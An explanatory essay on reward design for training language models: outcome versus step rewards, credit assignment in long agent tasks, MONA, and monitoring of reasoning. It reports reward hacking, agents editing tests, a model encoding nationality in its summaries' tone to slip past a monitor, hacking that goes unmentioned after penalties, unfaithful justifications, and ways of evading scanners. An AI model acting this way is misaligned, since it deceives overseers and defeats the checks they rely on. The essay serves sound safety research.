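DeepSeek did not release R1-Zero as its main product. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, and its training did little for writing or open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model to imitate thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, even though this reward slightly lowered performance.

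The developers later added learned reward models for general requests. One scored the helpfulness of the final response, and another scored the safety of the whole output, including the reasoning. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training led to reward hacking. AIME accuracy ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's, while the score on ArenaHard, a test of general assistance, rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Outcome checks had already produced most of the mathematical ability, but the general improvement came with imitation and learned rewards.

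By November 2025, DeepSeek was using a learned reward for mathematics too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking final answers rewards correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, and that many proofs have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs as valid. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

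Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the first training data. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs, so it could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly while listing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore added a second model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Including its assessment in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the fault lists from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

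The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. If its output has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its fault list)

A proof that scores 0 earns a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately admits the flaws, and nothing if it declares the proof perfect. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by fixing its errors before it finishes, and still gains something by admitting those it can't fix.

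This approach also deals with two of DeepSeek's earlier objections to learned rewards. As the proof writer improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. They generated several assessments of each proof and ran further checks to confirm the reported faults. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search in which verification helped to choose and refine proofs. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's assessments of them.

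*DeepSeekMath-V2* counts against the conclusion that developers should use only verifiable rewards, because a learned model scores its proofs. But it doesn't support crediting individual steps. The verifier examines the steps but gives the whole proof one score, as with the marking schemes that reduced miracle steps, so a model can't build up reward by adding sound but useless lines.

### What published work shows about practice in 2026

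More recent research also uses judge models where no fixed check exists. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for information and write reports. A judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on a list of criteria written for that question, weighted by importance. The combined score makes up half the reward, format and citations a fifth each, and the use of search a tenth. Each attempt again gets one total reward, and GRPO compares these totals.

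*R2-Write* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, reports that most existing methods still reward only the final answer. Its own method also rewards the reasoning. A language model picks out the passages where the policy recognises a problem and proposes a solution, and the process reward is the average score of these passages. Averaging removes the incentive to add more passages of the same quality. The policy gets this reward only if its final answer also earns a positive reward, so good-looking reflection can't compensate for a failed answer. VeriGate, by contrast, used step scores only when every attempt had failed.

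These are research methods, and they don't show what the leading developers do. *Kimi k1.5* is almost two years old and may no longer describe Moonshot's training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its strongest version outperformed all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks, but such scores compare whole systems, which differ in much more than their rewards. None of these accounts describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Qwen team reward their current models. Some of today's best models may also have learned from scores on their reasoning, so we can't tell from their success whether outcome rewards are enough.

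## Whether long tasks need credit for single steps

The fourth premise of the argument for outcome rewards is that a single reward at the end is enough, even for long tasks. An agent repairing a program may take a hundred turns, compared with one for a model answering a maths question, but under outcome supervision it still gets only one reward.

According to Zhang, agents typically take 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Fixing a bug in a real software project, as in SWE-bench, takes 20 to more than 100 turns. Operating a desktop computer takes 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens.

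### How noise grows with the number of turns

Giving every turn the same credit penalises useful searches in failed attempts and rewards pointless ones in successful attempts. These errors average out over many attempts, but longer tasks have more of them.

Imagine a task in which the policy chooses at random between two options at every turn. At one turn, the better option raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The choices at the other m turns make no difference. Each success counts as roughly +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. Over N attempts, the useful choice gets an average push of 0.025 in the right direction, while the m idle choices together get a random push of about

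0.5 × √(m/N)

With 16 attempts and one idle turn, the random push is 0.125, five times the useful one. With 99 idle turns, it is about 1.24, or 50 times the useful one. Shrinking the random push to the size of the useful one takes 400 attempts in the first case and almost 40,000 in the second. The idle turns matter because the same weights produce every turn, so a random change learned at one turn can disturb the others.

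Zhang similarly estimates that each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. But Zhang later says there is no universal multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline, the attempts the policy produces and how the updates for different turns overlap. The second statement is safer. In the example, every idle choice is a coin toss, but if the policy took one option 99% of the time, that turn would contribute about 25 times less variance. This may be why CARL, a method in Zhang's survey, could match its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates by updating only the actions the policy was most uncertain about.

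Noisy credit may also cause agents to repeat themselves. Zhang describes an experiment called RAGEN, in which agents trained on one reward per attempt began repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters. RAGEN's developers attribute this to the noise. Zhang treats it as a failure seen in one study, not a general law.

### The cost of testing one step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one option at a certain turn really gives 55% success and the other 50%. With n attempts for each option, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

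1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

Estimating the difference between two options to within five percentage points takes about 770 attempts per option, or 1,540 in all. With that many attempts, a true difference of five points would be statistically distinguishable from zero only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,560 attempts per option. In one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, an attempt averages 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so the 1,540-attempt test would use about 200 million tokens.

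However, training doesn't need a separate experiment for each step. The same 1,540 attempts can provide evidence about every turn, just as one trial can vary several treatments at once. But comparable situations must recur for this to work, and two long attempts soon diverge.

Branching from a saved state avoids this problem. If the choice comes at turn 90 of 100, each continuation takes about 10 turns instead of 100. If it comes at turn 3, each continuation still takes about 97 turns.

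Branching can also reduce the number of continuations needed, because it removes the variation that earlier turns cause. Suppose half of all attempts reach the choice in a good position, with a 90% chance of success, and half in a bad one, with a 10% chance. If the better option raises the 90% to 95%, detecting that difference by branching from the good position takes about 210 continuations per option. If the chance of success at the branch is near 50%, detecting a five-point difference still takes 770 per option.

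Branching at every turn takes far more computation. With eight continuations per turn, Monte Carlo labels require 8 × (T − 1)/2 times as many turns as the original attempt of T turns, because each continuation has to finish the task. That is 36 times as many for a 10-turn task and 396 times as many for a 100-turn task. Resetting a software environment can also take seconds to minutes, according to Zhang, whereas restarting a maths solution takes almost no time. AgentPRM, another method in the survey, avoids the continuations by training a value model on the differences between successive estimates. Its developers report eight times better sample efficiency than with Monte Carlo labels.

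### A theorem about outcome labels

Jia and colleagues respond to the argument from noise by proving that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, provided the data cover the situations that matter. They also proved that advantages can serve as step rewards.

Their method starts with n recorded attempts, each with its total reward but no breakdown by step. It fits a function r̂ that gives every step a number, so that the numbers in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

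|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

As before, J is the expected reward, H is the number of steps, and C is the coverage ratio, meaning that π takes any step in a given situation at most C times as often as the data contain it. J_r̂ is the reward that the fitted function predicts, c is a constant, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one.

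For a fixed error, the required n grows in proportion to C and H³. Standard methods that use step rewards also need data in proportion to C, so outcome labels add at most a polynomial factor in H. This factor can be large, since H³ is a thousand times greater for 100 steps than for 10. Jia and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could remove it.

The theorem rules out exponential growth. Suppose the data come from a policy that tosses a coin between two options at every step, while the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation depends only on how many steps have passed, C is 2 however long the task is. But in a task of H steps, the data contain the new policy's exact sequence only once in 2ᴴ attempts, which is about once in 1,000 for 10 steps and once in 10³⁰ for 100. A simpler analysis would depend on 2ᴴ instead of C.

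It is surprising that coverage of single steps is enough, because a fitted function could give one step too much reward and a later step too little, and still get the total right. The proof shows that this can't do much harm when different routes pass through the same situation. Suppose an agent can reach a web page by a search or a link, and then press button A or button B. The data contain every combination except the link followed by B. For the total errors in the fitted rewards,

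error(link, B) = error(link, A) + error(search, B) − error(search, A)

If the three errors on the right are close to zero, the fourth must be too, even though the data doesn't include that route. More generally, the errors from all the routes into a frequently visited situation must be nearly equal, or the totals would vary. Only situations that are rare in the data can be exceptions, and C limits how often the new policy reaches them.

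This reasoning fails if the situation includes the whole text so far. A page reached by a search and the same page reached by a link are then different situations because their transcripts differ, so the equation no longer holds. Routes never merge, and since the last situation contains the entire attempt, C becomes as large as the ratio for whole sequences. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level language models in their analysis of a method for training on preferences. They expect the bound to help more in areas such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state. Agents fall in between. Two series of edits may leave identical files on a disk, but a policy that reads its full transcript is still in a different situation after each.

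The theorem also uses a narrow notion of process supervision, in which the labels show how the total reward divides among the steps. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing before, those labels are all zero until the last step, and the learner gets almost no new information from them. The theorem doesn't cover labels that mark when a search brought the agent closer to the answer, which carry different information.

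The theorem also doesn't justify giving every step the same credit, as GRPO does, because its method first uses the outcomes to learn a reward for each step. It supports collecting only outcome labels more than it supports training only on outcome rewards.

### Credit for turns in agent training

Experiments can test more directly whether agents benefit from finer credit. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions that require searching through several documents. After each tool result, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how probable the correct answer has become. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the basic credit for a turn is

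log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

A turn that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small, and a turn that leaves it unchanged earns nothing. In one example, the question was where a Filipino Olympian had beaten a Nepali boxer. Opening a match report that named the venue earned +5.86, while a later text search that only confirmed it earned 0.00. Training adds a version of this credit, with a weight of 0.2, to the usual GRPO advantage.

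*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment's replies instead. In ALFWorld, a reply such as "You open" counts as progress and "Nothing happens" counts as failure. The paper's method, EFCA, also detects runs of recent turns without progress, and combines the two signals into a weight that raises or lowers the return for each step. Neither EFCA nor TRACE needs extra attempts, but TRACE has to run the frozen model over every attempt, whereas matching phrases takes almost no compute.

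| Method | Test | Turn limit in training | Model | GRPO | With turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Average of four search benchmarks | 60 | Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE | Average of four search benchmarks | 60 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| EFCA | ALFWorld | 50 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.9 | 95.3 |
| EFCA | ALFWorld | 50 | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 96.0 |
| EFCA | WebShop, success rate | 30 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.4 | 75.9 |
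| EFCA | WebShop, success rate | 30 | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 78.9 |

Finer credit helped in every comparison, but outcome rewards alone produced most of the gain in the search experiments. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed document collection, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2. GRPO, which used only outcome rewards, raised this to 30.0, and TRACE, which gave finer credit, raised it to 35.6. GRPO therefore achieved 80% of TRACE's gain, and the proportion was about the same for the larger model. TRACE also learned faster. After 160 updates, the larger model trained with TRACE had passed the score that GRPO reached after 200.

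These tasks were shorter than their turn limits suggest. Tao and colleagues also checked their credit formula on 830 attempts at BrowseComp-Plus questions. Those attempts contained 3,742 tool turns, an average of 4.5 per attempt, while the limit was 60.

EFCA's new signals account for only part of its 17-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld. Huo and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper and built EFCA on HGPO, an existing method for giving credit to steps. HGPO alone scored 92.0 with the smaller model, so the new signals added 3.3 points. With only one of the two signals, the score was 91.0 or 91.4, slightly below HGPO's. We can't tell how much the signals added for the larger model, because the results table lists the same HGPO scores for both models, which is probably a copying error.

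Much of the advantage over GRPO comes from comparing similar steps. GiGPO, another method in the ALFWorld comparison, compares steps that different attempts took from the same state, using the attempts' rewards. It scored 90.9 with the smaller model without any learned step scorer. But in Tao and colleagues' search experiments, it did worse than GRPO with both models, probably because attempts often return to the same state in a small simulated house but rarely do in a search transcript. If so, the merging of routes that Jia and colleagues' proof relies on also matters in practice.

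Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a third source of credit in *PBSD*. They compared the probability of each turn under the ordinary policy with its probability when the same model is told the correct answer. If knowing the answer makes a turn more likely, the turn gets more credit in a successful attempt and a smaller penalty in a failed one. A search agent with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 35.8% on 300 BrowseComp questions, compared with 32.3% for GRPO, a difference of about ten questions. The method has to score each attempt twice, with and without the answer. Three other methods in the same comparison scored between 28.3% and 32.0%, below GRPO, so a more elaborate training signal doesn't automatically do better.

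### How fair the comparisons are

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment. Forty compared their method with training that gives one reward to the whole attempt, but only 19 used the same model, data and budget for both. The other 21 matched them partly. Of the 42 papers, ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Half quantified the overhead of their method.

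These gaps matter because a developer could spend the same computation on more attempts. A method that beats GRPO over an equal number of updates may lose to it over equal GPU hours, especially if the method runs extra continuations. Zhang found no paper that systematically answers whether many attempts with crude credit are better than fewer attempts with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that crude credit may be the better use of computation for short reasoning tasks, and precise credit for long agent tasks.

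Nobody has tested the conjecture well on very long tasks, where it matters most. According to Zhang, researchers have mainly evaluated these methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to more than 100. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and concludes that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond by creating denser ones. This trend shows what researchers expect to help, but testing whether it does requires a comparison at equal cost.

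### Helping outcome rewards with long tasks

Defenders of outcome rewards can argue that more attempts average out random noise but don't remove a learned scorer's systematic errors. The number of attempts needed may be very large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, and the same number of attempts at software tasks, at 131,000 tokens each, would take about 700 billion tokens.

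A curriculum starts with short tasks and makes them longer as the policy improves. Suppose a task succeeds only if every turn goes right, and each turn goes right 95% of the time. A five-turn task then succeeds 77% of the time and a 100-turn task only 0.6% of the time. In about 91% of groups of 16 attempts at the long task, every attempt fails and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If training on short tasks raises the success rate per turn to 99%, the long task succeeds 37% of the time and almost every group contains a success. The policy also makes fewer random choices by then, which reduces the noise.

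Starting with short tasks works only if long tasks consist of skills that a model can learn from short ones. An early design decision that causes trouble 80 turns later may never come up in a five-turn exercise. Choosing the curriculum can also involve assigning credit to steps. ACPO, a method in Zhang's survey, estimates how much each step contributes and starts with problems where a few steps account for most of the result.

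A third option is to reward milestones. An agent repairing a program could earn part of its reward when the program first compiles and more as further tests pass. If ten milestones divide a 100-turn task evenly and each reward goes only to the turns since the last milestone, each reward is spread over ten turns instead of a hundred. But a hasty fix that passes the next test then earns the full reward for that milestone, even if it makes a later test harder to pass.

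Rewarding milestones can also lead to reward hacking. If the agent earns a reward every time a test goes from failing to passing, it can collect more reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. The potential-based rule of Ng, Harada and Russell prevents this by subtracting as much reward for breaking the test as it adds for repairing it.

Rewarding milestones is a form of process supervision because it gives feedback partway through an attempt, even though a fixed check computes the rewards. The argument's conclusion would therefore have to change from "reward only final results" to "reward only what a fixed check can confirm". Even that may be too strict for agents whose work is only partly checkable. Zhang describes a design that uses automatic checks for turns such as running code or querying a database, and a judge model for turns such as planning. Combining the two worked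 better than using either alone.

### Whether turn credit pays for idle turns

TRACE's basic credits for successive turns cancel in the same way as potential-based rewards. A search often helps only when the agent opens a result on the next turn, so Tao and colleagues spread the credit backwards. Each turn gets a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64.

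This lets a turn receive credit for coming just before a useful one. Leaving aside a further term tied to the outcome, opening the match report in the boxing question receives 5.86/2.44, or 2.40. An idle turn inserted just before it would receive 0.8 × 5.86/2.44, or 1.92. Looking further ahead strengthens the effect, and the longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried scored 28.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, below GRPO's 30.0. They ran each setting only once, so the difference may be chance.

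Tian and colleagues' method gives most idle turns the same credit as GRPO does, because it leaves a turn's credit unchanged if the model is about as likely to produce that turn with the answer as without it. Writing style could still distort the credit. Suppose a model writes more confidently when told the answer, and this raises the weight of a confident but idle remark by 0.2. In a group where half the attempts succeed, the remark gets +1.2 in a success and −0.8 in a failure, instead of +1 and −1. Its average credit is then +0.2, although it contributes nothing, and more attempts won't remove the error.

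EFCA can favour idle actions more directly. Opening a cupboard irrelevant to the task still produces the favourable reply "You open". During training, the average weight on a step rose to between 1.4 and 1.5. Huo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more actions were effective, but a policy that had learned to trigger favourable replies would produce the same rise. The damage is limited because the weight multiplies a return from the task's own reward, so opening cupboards can't replace finishing the task.

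All three methods kept the outcome reward, and none produced a collapse like those in the maths experiments with summed step scores. An outcome reward isn't always enough protection, since fixed turn scores in the film-editing experiment led to far more tool calls and worse work despite it. TRACE's agents also began taking more turns earlier in training than GRPO's, but their accuracy rose too, which suggests that many of the extra turns were useful.

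A developer can make that distinction only by measuring success separately from the turn scores. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An evaluation that gave points for opening cupboards would count EFCA's idle actions as an improvement.

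## Whether overseeing a model's reasoning requires rewarding it

The fourth premise must also hold for oversight. Even if outcome rewards make a model capable, people may want to follow how it reaches its results so they can notice when it cheats on a test or misleads a user. Advocates of process supervision argue that developers should reward reasoning that people can follow. Opponents reply that rewarding the reasoning would make it less trustworthy as evidence.

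### The case for rewarding understandable steps

Uesato and colleagues argue that process feedback selects for steps that people understand, because annotators have to understand a step before they can approve it. Outcome feedback has no such limit, so training may find an obscure strategy if that is the easiest way to a high score. In their example, a program can reward computer chip layouts for low power consumption and small area without anyone knowing why a layout works, while feedback on each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge. Process supervision keeps training within what people can judge, which makes it safer but also more limited.

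Their other argument concerns tampering, where a model interferes with the source of its reward, like the assistant that steers its users' preferences. A developer could penalise tampering only if someone could detect it, and it would be hard to tell whether an assistant had changed what its users want. Judging each action on its own removes the incentive to tamper, so nobody has to detect it.

Sounder reasoning may also make it easier to tell which answers to trust. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline to answer the 30% of questions on which a reward model was least confident. This cut the error rate on the remaining questions about fivefold for models trained to imitate human solutions, but only threefold for a model trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps are sound.

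Lightman and colleagues call it "inherently safer" to reward reasoning that people endorse. Some safety methods make a model less capable. This loss is known as an alignment tax, and it can discourage developers from using such methods. Lightman and colleagues report a negative tax, because their PRM beat their ORM at selecting solutions. In training, though, the tax can be large, since step scores led some policies to pad their answers or write almost nothing.

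A model's written steps may not be what produced its answer, even if people endorse every step. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, and they urge particular caution where a model might deceive.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter kind of process supervision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address hacks that need at least two steps, where neither step would earn the reward alone. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all later rewards. MONA credits it only with

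r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn a long plan this way if the overseer sees the point of each step. But it gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off later, because the later reward never reaches the earlier action.

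One of their experiments used loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that used cash flow and ignored nationality would therefore be right about 70% of the time.

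The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also credited the rewriting step, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little money she had left.

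The monitor detected very little, and its average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. To confirm that the code mattered, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. Performance fell sharply for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but barely changed for the MONA model. The MONA model scored about as high as was possible without using nationality.

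This result counts against simply adding step scores to an outcome reward. The monitor already scored the first step, but ordinary reinforcement learning still favoured a summary that looked acceptable but secretly helped the decision. PRIME, VeriGate and TRACE all keep an outcome reward that can credit early steps for later success. They can improve accuracy without providing the protection Uesato and colleagues hoped for.

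The source of the step labels also matters. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from it and checking the result. Hacking returned because the model learned to sway the frozen copy through the summary's tone. Monte Carlo labels also depend on results, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out for MONA, including those of Math-Shepherd. One of the cheapest sources of step labels therefore can't provide this kind of safety.

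The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and encoded it in the tone, which they think was because it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The penalty therefore probably didn't cause the hidden code. The reward for the decision seems to have been enough, which suggests that training on outcomes alone could produce the same code.

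### What MONA gives up

The two-move game that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie used as a counterexample also shows that MONA can lead to less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Going left earns 1 if a good second move follows and 0 otherwise, while going right earns 2/3 with a good second move and 1/2 otherwise. Suppose the overseer doesn't know the good second moves, and so expects 0 from the left and 1/2 from the right. MONA trains the agent to go right, where it learns the good second move from the immediate reward and earns 2/3. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn to go left and earn 1.

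If the overseer had known about the good moves, MONA would have lost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy when the overseer's foresight is perfect. They also prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under some expert policy, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. In the game, MONA earns 2/3, which is better than the 1/2 that a policy could earn at most if it always made the bad second move.

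The MONA paper gives "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, as an example of what MONA would probably miss. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so a human overseer probably would not have approved it. Missing such a move in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the reward.

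An overseer with good foresight may also be hard to build. In a small grid game, an agent must push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can block the camera with another box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's data, that after ordinary reinforcement learning the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

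Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned overseer. The best version also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have needed more training.

MONA can also give spurious step credit, because the overseer scores how useful an action looks. It avoids the worst effect of summing step scores, because the rewards for idle steps don't add to the credit of earlier ones. But if the overseer approves of a useless check, no later result will lower that check's credit.

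MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits into one step, such as writing code that only recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose hacks developers can probably still detect and fix. They see a use for it where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

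The opposing case starts from the premise that reasoning is useful evidence. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can read it before anyone notices the cheating in the result. But if training penalises the model for writing such plans, it can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing one down. Earlier experiments found that penalising signs of misbehaviour could make the signs disappear while the misbehaviour continued.

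In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained hacking-related terms. Meanwhile, solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.

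Anyone who tracked only the hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while hacking was increasing. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%. But almost two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned at the end, so a monitor could have learned a lot from reading the reasoning.

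In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking. The reward for successful results could have produced that by itself.

The accident also differs from ordinary process supervision because a penalty for shortcuts directly discourages a model from mentioning them, whereas a PRM that checks algebra doesn't. But the policies that learned to write steps such as "Plug numbers into formula" show that a PRM can change what a model writes without improving its work.

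### Reasoning, finished work and monitoring

People in this debate often conflate three things a developer can do: reward the private reasoning a model writes before it acts, reward its visible actions and finished work, or monitor the reasoning without rewarding it.

Spurious credit is most harmful when the reward is for private reasoning. Suppose a scorer gives credit for "let me double-check" whether or not any checking follows. Training makes the phrase more common, and a person who reads it can no longer take it as a sign that the model checked its work. The reward becomes less accurate, and people lose some of the evidence they would use to notice the problem.

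Visible actions can also earn spurious credit, as when an agent opens an irrelevant cupboard and gets a favourable reply. But actions have effects outside the text, so a fixed check can sometimes establish whether a file changed or a program ran. A finished proof can be judged on whether its argument is valid, regardless of whether it records how the model found it. A developer can reward whole proofs, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, without rewarding the private reasoning.

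However, rewards for visible work can also affect private reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped it from mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

Monitoring a model's reasoning without rewarding it can't cause spurious credit, because the monitor assigns no credit. It may miss a hack or raise a false alarm, but these errors don't affect the reward. This protection weakens if developers use the alarms to choose between models. If they train ten models and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may select the one whose hacks are hardest to detect.

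### Tricks that the final check accepts

A developer can monitor a model's reasoning while rewarding only the result. But outcome-only training also rewards any trick that the final check accepts. Suppose an agent must repair a program and receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. In 40% of attempts it tries an honest repair, which works half the time. In the other 60% it edits the tests so that they pass, and in half of these it states this plan in its reasoning.

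Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches 90% of the stated plans but only 20% of the silent ones. The table shows the average GRPO advantage of each kind of attempt under three rules. The first rewards only passing tests. The second gives zero reward to any attempt the monitor flags. The third is the same as the first, except that the developer has locked the tests so the agent can't edit them.

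| Kind of attempt | Share | Tests only | Zero if flagged | Locked tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 40% | −0.75 | +0.06 | +0.75 |
| Edits the tests and states the plan | 30% | +0.50 | −0.74 | −0.50 |
| Edits the tests silently | 30% | +0.50 | +0.66 | −0.50 |

When only the tests determine the reward, cheating becomes more common, but the agent gains nothing by hiding it. When the monitor's alarms also affect the reward, silent cheating gets more reward than honest work. Locking the tests makes honest repair the only kind of attempt with a positive advantage. The monitor is still useful because the developer can learn from the agent's stated plans that the tests need locking.

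Google describes a similar policy in its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company says it uses signals from its monitors to help harden its systems. To keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, it says, "we avoid training directly against our monitors". It says it also avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal, and it encourages other developers to preserve transparent reasoning.

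Some developers have left reasoning out of the reward, but DeepSeek-R1's language and safety rewards included it. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read, but readable reasoning may still omit what influenced the answer. DeepSeek described this training in 2025 and may have changed it since.

Repairing the check works only if someone recognises the trick. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money and discovers it can send ransomware by email. A scanner catches the malicious code at first, but if training penalises detected attempts, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Keeping the scanner out of the reward avoids teaching that evasion, but the agent would still earn money from any attack that nobody noticed. The strongest reason to consider MONA is that it limits how far later results can reinforce earlier actions,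 even when no one can identify the trick.

### How much unrewarded reasoning reveals

Reasoning that no one rewards can still be misleading. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests in which researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. Although only the answers were rewarded, the models often invented justifications for them instead of mentioning the hints.

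Leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make an explanation useless, though. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found a hint can influence written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed because they didn't mention the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

Reading more of the reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 51% when it saw the full reasoning as well as the actions. According to Exame, OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor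 couldn't see from the actions alone.

Google therefore has a good reason to monitor actions as well as reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that, after outcome training, written reasoning had little influence on the answer for some tasks and much more for others. Monitoring a model's reasoning should be more informative on tasks where the model needs to write out that reasoning to reach the answer.
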